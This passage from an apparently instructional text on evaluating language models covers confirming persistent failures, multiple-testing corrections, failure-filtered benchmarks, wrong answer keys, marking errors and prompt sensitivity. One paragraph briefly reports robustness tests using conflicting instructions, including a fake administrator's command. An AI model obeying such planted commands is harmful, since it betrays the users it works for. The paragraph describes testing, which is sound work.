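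The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 1,000 questions, each test may be wrong with probability 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The required number of straight failures n then follows from

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.00005, which gives n = 194

The chance of even one false entry on the list is now at most 5%. But a question with p = 0.02 would fail 194 times in a row only 2% of the time, so the tester would probably confirm just one of the 50 hard questions in the example. The tester can catch more of them by allowing a few successes over more attempts, as with a single question, or by defining "hard" less strictly. To put p below 0.2 for every question on the list, the tester needs 45 straight failures on each, compared with 14 when testing a single question.

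Screening also reduces the number of straight failures needed to confirm a weakness. If five rounds leave 47 candidates, the correction divides by 47 instead of 1,000, and 134 straight failures are enough. These must all come from new attempts, not from the five screening rounds.

A tester who can tolerate a few wrong entries may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the questions declared hard. The standard method comes from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg. It begins with a P-value for each question, meaning the probability of a result at least as extreme if the question were not hard. The tester sorts the P-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

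P₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i / 1,000

and then declares the first i questions hard. If 50 of the 1,000 questions fail every attempt, the threshold for all 50 is 0.0025, and 117 failures each are enough. On average, at most 5% of the declared questions will be wrong, provided that the tests are independent. That is a sensible standard for a list that developers will use to look for patterns. For a public claim about each individual question, Bonferroni is the better choice.

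### Benchmarks built from failures

Some benchmarks apply a failure filter on purpose, because questions that every model answers correctly can't separate strong models from weak ones. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went on to human review only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

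Models from before the benchmark's release then scored about 3% to 9% on the finished set, another example of regression to the mean. The organizers attribute these scores to noise, because a model may guess right on one run and wrong on another, and they warn against reading small changes near zero as progress. The filter also tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail. Later audits found many errors.

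A more recent benchmark, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), measures the bias. Linguists were asked to write sentences in 30 languages that would trick a model into misjudging whether the grammar was correct. A sentence qualified if it fooled at least two of five models, each judging it once at temperature 0. This filter is lenient for a yes-or-no question. If all five models guessed at random, 81% of sentences would qualify. Even if each model were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, 8% would still qualify.

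Burkert and colleagues then narrowed the 110 to 140 valid sentences per language to the 100 that the most models had misjudged, while keeping a balance between correct and incorrect sentences of similar length. The best of more than 50 models scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is for the hardest sentences the linguists could find, and a model could do much better on ordinary text.

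The five models used as filters did particularly badly. Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on sentences that had qualified without help from a given developer's model. Compared with the rest of the field, Meta's models gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. Two newer xAI models, Grok 4.20 and 4.3, had also lost points, although only an older xAI model had served as a filter. Google's models gained 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, so the filter did not noticeably distort the results of the developers at the top of the ranking. This comparison between developers doesn't measure how much harder the chosen sentences are than typical ones.

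Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four language-understanding datasets and removed the questions that a chosen model answered easily, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters lowered nearly every model's scores. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model exceeded 45% after the strictest filtering.

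The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when the questions had been filtered with a version of itself, and none rose. On the two datasets where Phang and colleagues could check, the filtering favored questions on which human annotators disagreed. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering models to measure how hard the questions are. Their models are long out of date, but the *M-GATE* results show the same bias in current ones.

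The collection of 1,000 mathematics problems is another example. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in the screening, solved 6.2% of them on a single attempt, compared with 0.23% for the model that had failed them all during screening. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in ability, but problems chosen because one model failed them are a poor basis for comparing that model with another.

### When selection is legitimate

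A good reply to these objections is that it doesn't matter how a tester finds a question if the reported score comes from fresh attempts. The model has the same probability p of answering a given question correctly on a new attempt, whether the question came from a random draw or from a list of past failures. Selection distorts only the results that the tester used to choose the questions. On this view, searching for failures is an efficient way to find weak spots.

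Research on model rankings supports the principle. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out that among equally good models, luck inflates the scores near the top of a leaderboard and deflates those near the bottom. They ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. A statistical correction reduced the error in the leader's score from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7, averaged over 14 benchmarks.

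Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study the same effect in prompts that developers choose for their high scores. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a separate set of questions, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to score it.

A tester looking for weak spots can follow the same steps. After screening, the tester freezes the list of questions, runs a planned number of new attempts on each and reports all the results. The bias returns if the tester drops every question the model answered correctly at least once and reports a success rate of zero for the rest.

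Fresh attempts give an unbiased success rate for the chosen questions, but not for the wider subject they came from. If someone searches a million sums and finds a hundred that a model always gets wrong, those failures are persistent, but the model may still be excellent at arithmetic. To make a claim about a model's Finnish grammar from *M-GATE*, for example, a tester would need new Finnish sentences that nobody had chosen for their difficulty.

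### What happened when researchers tested again

Retesting collected failures shows how much it matters to confirm them. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites a mathematics problem until a model fails it. The program started with problems the model had answered correctly. A second language model reworded each problem up to 15 times, checking whether the meaning had stayed the same and whether the tested model's answer was wrong. The search stopped at the first failure, so each problem had up to 15 chances to produce one.

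Hou and colleagues then gave two models five more attempts at each rewording that had defeated them:

| | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B: right on retest | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B: right on retest | 54% | 46% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are reproducible. But in the retests, the models answered about half of the supposed failures correctly, which suggests that many were chance results. The paper reports only the average, not how many rewordings failed all five retests, so the number of persistent failures is unknown. The researchers also raised the temperature from 0 in the original search to 0.6 in the retests, which may explain some of the correct answers.

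Their other check supports the same conclusion. They gave each model as many attempts at each original problem as the search had used, then counted the problems with at least one failure. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B on grade-school problems, repetition produced a failure on 39% of problems, compared with 62% for rewording. Across both models and both sets of problems, repetition produced 64% to 88% as many failures as rewording. Rewording seems to make problems harder, but by much less than the headline failure rates suggest.

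Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, retested a difference between models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one, and counted how often a model rejected the impossible version. After scoring the first nine pairs, they fixed their analysis plan, added the other 21, and based their main tests on those 21 alone.

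In the first round, two of Anthropic's newer models did far better than their predecessors. On the 21 new pairs, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 impossible problems that Sonnet 5 had accepted, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a split at least that lopsided would be 2/2¹⁸, or about 0.000008. Yang and Wang planned six comparisons, so they adjusted the P-values with Holm's method, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction that multiplies the smallest P-value by six, the next by five and so on. Sonnet's adjusted P-value was still only 0.00005. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 15 problems to 1, with an adjusted P-value of 0.0026.

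About a day later, Yang and Wang ran the four models again. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 appeared again, although a usage limit cut the test short. On the ten new pairs available for both models, Sonnet 5.5 won 9 to 0, with an adjusted P-value of 0.016. Three of Sonnet 5's attempts had ended without a reply, and without them the score was 6 to 0, which is too few wins to be significant. Yang and Wang had also chosen the types of problem partly because Sonnet 5 failed them, so the comparison may exaggerate Sonnet 5's weakness.

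The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 almost disappeared. Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, and on the 21 new pairs the score was 2 to 0. In three earlier runs, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29. If its attempts were independent and its success probabilities had stayed the same, a fall to 12 would have been practically impossible. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its behavior varies more between runs than the first three suggested. More attempts during the first round would probably not have revealed the problem, because Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in all three of those runs.

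## Is the question or the marking at fault?

Repeated attempts cannot expose a wrong answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DROP, a reading test. The question is how many days passed between the end of a battle on September 29 and an execution on October 10. The official answer is 12, but the correct one is 11. If a model answers 11 in each of 30 attempts, the usual calculation will put its success probability below 0.1 with 95% confidence, even though it counted the days correctly every time.

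Stricter testing makes this worse. Take the 1,000 invented questions from the last section, and suppose that 30 of the 900 easy ones have wrong keys and that the model never happens to give the official wrong answer. Demanding more failures in a row removes sound questions from the list, but it never removes a wrong key:

| Failures in a row | Questions left | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
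| None yet | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 148 | 20% |
| 5 | 77 | 39% |
| 59 | 45 | 66% |
| 194 | 31 | 97% |

A tester who followed the Bonferroni correction and demanded 194 straight failures would end up with a list made almost entirely of wrong keys.

### Cleaning fifteen old benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues measured how much of models' apparent failure comes from faulty questions. They sampled questions from fifteen older benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. Models already did well on most of these benchmarks, and researchers tended to blame the remaining errors on the questions.

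Several leading models answered each question, and a person inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. When the official answer was the only fault, the researchers corrected it. They removed questions that lacked essential information, had several reasonable answers or contradicted themselves. One word problem, for example, began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. The researchers called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, because a perfect score should be possible on them.

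They removed 310 of the 3,062 text questions and corrected the answers to 26 more, so about 11% were faulty. Two program-generated logic sets had no faults, while 90 of the 250 questions from the reading test SQuAD2.0 were faulty. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. They also removed 352 of 600 image questions, but they checked every one of these by hand and dropped both images in a pair if either was unclear.

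On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for at least three-quarters of the models' errors. Without those errors, the average number per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of word problems, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

After the cleaning, each of the 24 models and settings in the study still made at least one mistake on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions and at least three on the 195 Winograd questions. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. The models ran at temperature 0.5, and the error counts don't separate persistent failures from chance ones.

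Even a hand-checked answer key can be disputed. In one supposed failure, the model has to work out an employee's annual salary after three more years at her company. She earns $600 a month and has just completed her fifth year, after which employees get a yearly raise of 10% of their initial salary. Six models answered $10,080, which Vendrow and colleagues count as an error. That answer is right if she gets her first raise immediately, but if she has to wait a year for it, the answer is $9,360.

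The clearest real weakness showed up on a DROP question about which of two events happened second. Nine models named the first event, including several that had worked out the correct order in their reasoning.

To see whether this was a general problem, Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 paragraphs about history and choose two events from each. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the events in the question. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed more than 85% of these 100 questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many other models failed at least a quarter, although the median error rate on DROP as a whole was under 3%. Wrong answer keys can't explain the result, because some models had no trouble with the same questions.

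In a second, less severe pattern, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded the answer up by one about 20% of the time when a division came out to a prime number. That makes the model unreliable on such questions, but it isn't a persistent weak spot.

All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. A newer model's score on the original questions is also inconclusive. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested a Qwen3.6 model on 250 GSM8K problems that people had translated into Greek. It got 95.6% right and missed 11. Without a cleaned answer key, we can't tell how many of those 11 were the model's mistakes.

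### Faults that the models agree with

The platinum method examines only questions that some model got wrong. A flawed question stays in the set if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, or reads ambiguous wording the way the question's author did, so the 11% is a minimum. The cleaned scores are also somewhat too high, because the method removes undeserved failures but keeps undeserved successes.

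If an answer key is wrong and every model tested gives the same wrong answer, the question never appears among their failures, so the error matters little to someone looking for weak spots in those models. But a new model that answers the question correctly will be marked wrong, so each new model's failures need their own check.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a reduced version of the method on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams, reviewing only those that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong answer keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions with scores near zero were hard, depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models could not see. This version misses any wrong key that two or more models happen to match.

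### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was filtered for questions that models failed, which tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, and human review did not catch all of them. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. They had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, revised the set, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. After the release, they offered rewards for finding errors and announced a regularly updated version.

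In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The organizers put the figure at 18% for a similar group of questions. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, since their figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to fault a question. They argue that this rule is too strict, because sometimes only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer.

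*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. In one about metal fatigue, the official answer assumed a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question and answer, with help from several models that made eight attempts at each question. Two teams independently repaired the faulty questions, and another group of experts chose the final version. Of the 2,500, 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain. Some errors were plain, such as an answer key that gave the wrong part of the brain as the source of a paralysis of the eye muscles.

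The 1,143 revisions don't mean 1,143 wrong keys, because many changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues ran models five times on each text question. The right-hand column covers only questions whose wording or official answer had changed:

| Model | All text questions, before and after | Changed questions, before and after |
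|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9%, 29.0% | 8.3%, 43.1% |

For all four models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that about a quarter of the text questions had a new wording or answer.

After the revision, Grok did much better on the changed questions than on the whole set. The failure filter would explain this, since it normally rejected easy questions but let them through if their answer keys were wrong. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because models proposed some of the repairs after seeing earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, but the new keys may still lean toward what models tend to say.

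### When the marking program misreads an answer

A marking program can reject a correct answer even when the answer key is right, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in their own tests. They told the model to finish with a line such as "The answer is B", but the program searched the whole reply for options and kept the last one. If a model correctly answers B and then explains why C and D are wrong, the program records D and marks the reply wrong, though it would accept "The answer is B" alone.

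On one test, this error made a fine-tuned model look 29.8 percentage points better than its competitor. The gap was 18 standard errors, so it would have passed a significance test, and adding more questions would only have made it look more certain. The gap disappeared once the program looked for the requested line first and searched the rest of the reply only if that line was missing.

The same program also misread Greek numbers. Greek uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 17,500 is written 17.500, which the program read as seventeen and a half. It marked five correct answers wrong for this reason among 1,100 mathematics replies. It could also have accepted a wrong answer by reading 3,5 as 35.

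Sometimes the requested line is missing. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to reason in Greek, and at first it left out the line in 35% of its mathematics replies. It scored 74.6%, but 92.2% among the replies that included the line. The higher figure may overstate the model's ability, because the model may have left out the line more often on hard questions.

Some evaluations use a language model instead of fixed rules to mark answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini extracts the final answer and decides whether it matches the official one, allowing for different formats and small numerical differences. This can prevent many misreadings, but it doesn't protect against a wrong official answer, because o3-mini's instructions forbid it from solving the problem or arguing for a different answer.

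A reply can also end before it reaches an answer, because the model has hit the limit on how many tokens it can write, which often includes its thinking. The marking program then finds no answer, or picks up a number from an intermediate step, and records a failure. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so these failures cluster where a tester already expects the model to be weak.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

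A 2025 dispute over a paper by Apple researchers involved both output limits and impossible questions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, gradually increasing their size, with 25 attempts at each size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

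One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objects that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. But most models collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models chose to stop early, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

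Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This suggests they knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Lawsen's other objection invalidates part of the study. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Twenty-five failures would normally put p below 0.12 with 95% confidence, but we can't infer anything about the model from failures on a puzzle that has no solution.

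Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, giving another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten attempts at each puzzle. They note that models in the original study seldom got past five valid moves in River Crossing. Given only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and it had little trouble when the boat held two. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which have few routes to a solution. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

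Researchers asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no reply came near the output limit. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the output limit can't explain all the failures. But these failures don't prove that the model lacked the method. Eight disks take 255 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, would solve the puzzle only about 8% of the time.

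### A checking routine

A tester should begin by reading the raw replies. Screening usually leaves a short list of questions, so the tester can read several replies to each one and compare the model's final answer with the answer that the program recorded. If the interface reports why the model stopped writing, the tester can also check whether the reply was complete.

The next step is to count how often each final answer appears. If the wrong answers vary, the model is probably guessing or making different slips. If the same answer is repeatedly marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong, the question may have a second reasonable reading, or the model may be making the same mistake each time.

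Agreement between models doesn't settle which of these is true. In one of the platinum questions, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, and the bags cost $2 each. The correct answer is $24, but ten models answered $18 because they subtracted the absent guests twice. Zhai and colleagues likewise use agreement between models only as a reason to look more closely.

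Someone who has seen neither the answer key nor the models' answers should then solve the question and consider whether it has only one answer. For a puzzle like River Crossing, a program can search for a solution. A second person should check any proposed correction, since experts make mistakes too. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with an earlier expert revision of 100 mathematics questions, they found that an expert had changed one correct answer to a wrong one.

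If only the answer key was wrong, the tester can mark the saved replies again. If the wording had to change, the question is new and needs new attempts. The tester should also check a random sample of the questions the model passed, because some of those may have wrong keys too. If all 59 questions in a sample are sound, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passed questions are faulty.

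The report should list blank, cut-off and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers. Suppose 40 attempts produce 2 right answers, 25 wrong ones, 3 blanks, 8 cut-off replies and 2 that the program couldn't read. The success rate is 5% if all 13 incomplete or unreadable replies count as failures, and 7% if the tester leaves them out. It would be 38% if all 13 had been right.

Shojaee and colleagues left out replies that did not follow the requested format. This avoids some marking errors, but it can also hide attempts in which the model lost track of the task. A cut-off reply is a real failure for anyone who will use the model with the same length limit, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. The tester can raise the limit to check whether the model has the skill. This creates a new configuration, so the tester needs to repeat all 40 attempts, including the 32 that were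 not cut off.

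## Does the failure survive rewording, reformatting and more thinking?

A model can fail a sound, correctly marked question every time in one wording but pass it every time in another. Repeated attempts at the first wording would put the success probability near zero, but only for that wording, because the prompt is part of the configuration. To find out whether the question itself causes the failure, a tester has to vary the wording, the layout and sometimes the thinking budget.

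### Why a rewording can flip an answer

Every word of a prompt affects the scores the model gives each possible next token, so a rewording shifts those scores even when the meaning stays the same. The effect on the answer depends on how far ahead the right answer was. Suppose the right answer to a two-option question is A, and a rewording raises B's score by 1.5 relative to A's. If A was ahead by 5, the chance of answering A at temperature 1 falls from 99.3% to 97.1%. If A was ahead by only 1, it falls from 73% to 38%, and at temperature 0 the model's answer changes from A to B.

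Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, looked for this pattern in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They took questions each model had answered correctly and rewrote each one in six ways. Qwen answered 8.1% of the rewrites incorrectly, and Gemma 7.2%. They then predicted the failures from three measurements: the right answer's original lead, how far the rewrite had moved the model's internal state partway through the network, and how much the next layers enlarged that movement. Given one rewrite that caused a wrong answer and one that did not, the prediction ranked the first as riskier 95% of the time for Qwen and 91% for Gemma. With the lead alone, the figure for Qwen was 87%.

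In another experiment, they gave Qwen rewritten questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. Hardly any of these failures would count as persistent. But the model had to pick a letter without reasoning first, which probably makes it more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

### Changes that should not matter, and changes that do

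Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give an example about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. He has 190 in total. A tester could change the problem in several ways:

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Each sentence goes on its own line | 190 |
| Paraphrase | Oliver "gathers" kiwis | 190 |
| Names | Oliver becomes Mariam | 190 |
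| Irrelevant detail | Five of Sunday's kiwis are small | 190 |
| Numbers | He picks 45 on Friday | 193 |
| Extra step | He gives ten away | 180 |
| Missing information | Saturday's number is absent | Point out the gap |

A model with the necessary skill should cope with changes to a question's layout, phrasing, names, irrelevant details or order of multiple-choice options. Changing the numbers creates a new question of the same kind, adding a step creates a harder one, and removing necessary information tests a different skill. Failure after any of these three changes doesn't show whether the model can answer the original question.

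Paraphrases need checking because a careless one can change the question. Faghih and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if automatic checks, including judgments by other language models, found the same meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of pairs. Even so, if 2.5% of paraphrases ask something different, about one question in seven will have at least one faulty paraphrase among its six.

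### Early measurements

In 2023, a prompt's formatting could greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest found, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models and more worked examples in the prompt did not remove this sensitivity. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the format could reverse which of the two scored higher.

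Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding irrelevant details lowered it the most, by up to 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five kiwis because they were small and answered 185 instead of 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

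The evidence did not fully support that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reanalyzed the benchmark with 20 open-weight models, accounting for differences in question difficulty. It found that the drops in performance were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset, though it also identified some specific failures.

Part of the original argument was that scores varied too much between sets of 100 versions. Across 50 sets, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. But if a model had an 80% chance of solving each version, luck alone would produce a gap of about 18 points.

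### How much comes from rigid marking?

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt changes comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format. When a common automatic method scored the answers, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

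The automatic method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, rather than marking a written reply, so it can miss a right answer that the model would have phrased differently. Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on the same kind of scoring, which may explain some of the enormous spreads they found. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reduces the problem by scoring each option in its most probable paraphrase. Automatic marking can also work well without this change. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

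Language models used as judges have weaknesses too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts and found that no style of wording consistently made different models agree on scores.

A stable average can also hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On the factual test SimpleQA, 88% of questions got the same result with all 12 templates, but on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. Their conclusion that templates have minimal impact is fair for average scores, but a list of a model's weak spots on GPQA would depend heavily on the template.

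Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found the same contrast when they asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" barely affected the overall results, but it changed the success rate by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. They ran the model at temperature 0, so the 100 attempts were not independent draws, and server changes may explain part of these differences.

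The evidence for paraphrases is similar. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result in the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. All 13 models scored 3 to 6 points lower on paraphrased grade-school math problems than on the originals. The models may have seen the published wording in training, or the paraphrases may be slightly harder to follow.

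Faghih and colleagues' later study compared repeated attempts with equivalent wordings. Of the grade-school problems that the median model failed in the original wording, it answered 64% correctly in at least one other wording. That figure overstates the models' ability, because they had several chances at each problem. But the median model answered 28% correctly in most wordings, so more than a quarter of its apparent weaknesses were problems it usually gets right.

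Most of these experiments used small or older models. The newer *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the problems of the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and reported that accuracy fell from 90% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80% to 70% for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B. With 30 problems, those drops amount to one problem for the larger model and three for the smaller one.

### Seven kinds of change, four models

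Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, compared several kinds of change on the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. A language model generated 5,673 altered problems at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks admitted 4,473 of them. The table gives average scores, with larger changes to the text counting for more:

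| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typing errors and noise | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Longer context | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |
| Unanswerable questions | 70% | 66% | 71% | 77% |

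The two stronger models performed well under every change in wording, layout and context, but two other kinds of change exposed weaknesses in all four models.

The first was conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake administrator's command. Every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its baseline at some level of severity. Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct, although it is debatable whether a model should ignore every such command.

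The second was questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. Three of the models did so only 7% to 8% of the time, and Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time. The prompt included an instruction to give a final number, which may have led the models to calculate one. But with the same prompt, they identified missing information 92% to 95% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, as Sonnet 5.5 did on Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems.

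Each model answered each altered problem once. One answer per problem is enough to show that a type of change lowers average accuracy, but not whether a particular failure came from the change or from chance.

### Crossing wordings with attempts

To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, a tester can write several versions of each question and make several attempts at each version. This is called a crossed design. The invented results below show the number of successes in ten attempts at each of five wordings:

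| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Observed variance | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The observed variance is the sample variance of the five success rates. Even if wording made no difference, those rates would vary by chance, so the tester subtracts the variance that noise would produce:

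wording variance ≈ observed variance − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Here p̂ is the success rate for one wording and n is the number of attempts at it. A negative result counts as zero.

Questions A and B have the same overall success rate, 46%. On A, noise explains all the variation between wordings, so the model is unreliable however the tester words the question. On B, the wording variance is about 0.204, so success rates for individual wordings typically differ from the average by about 45 percentage points. A tester who used only wording 3 would have seen ten straight failures and might have called B a persistent weakness. C is the real candidate for a persistent weakness, since the model fails it almost every time in all five wordings.

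Repeating the same wordings doesn't make up for testing too few of them. If a model always fails five randomly chosen wordings, up to 45% of all wordings of that kind might still work, by the same calculation that applies to five failed attempts. With a fixed budget, adding wordings is usually better than adding attempts per wording, but the tester needs at least two attempts per wording to estimate the chance variation between attempts.

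Faghih and colleagues tested four models on 402 questions from three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and five attempts at each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

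Their disagreement rates also reveal how much wording matters, because

disagreement between wordings − disagreement within a wording = 2 × wording variance

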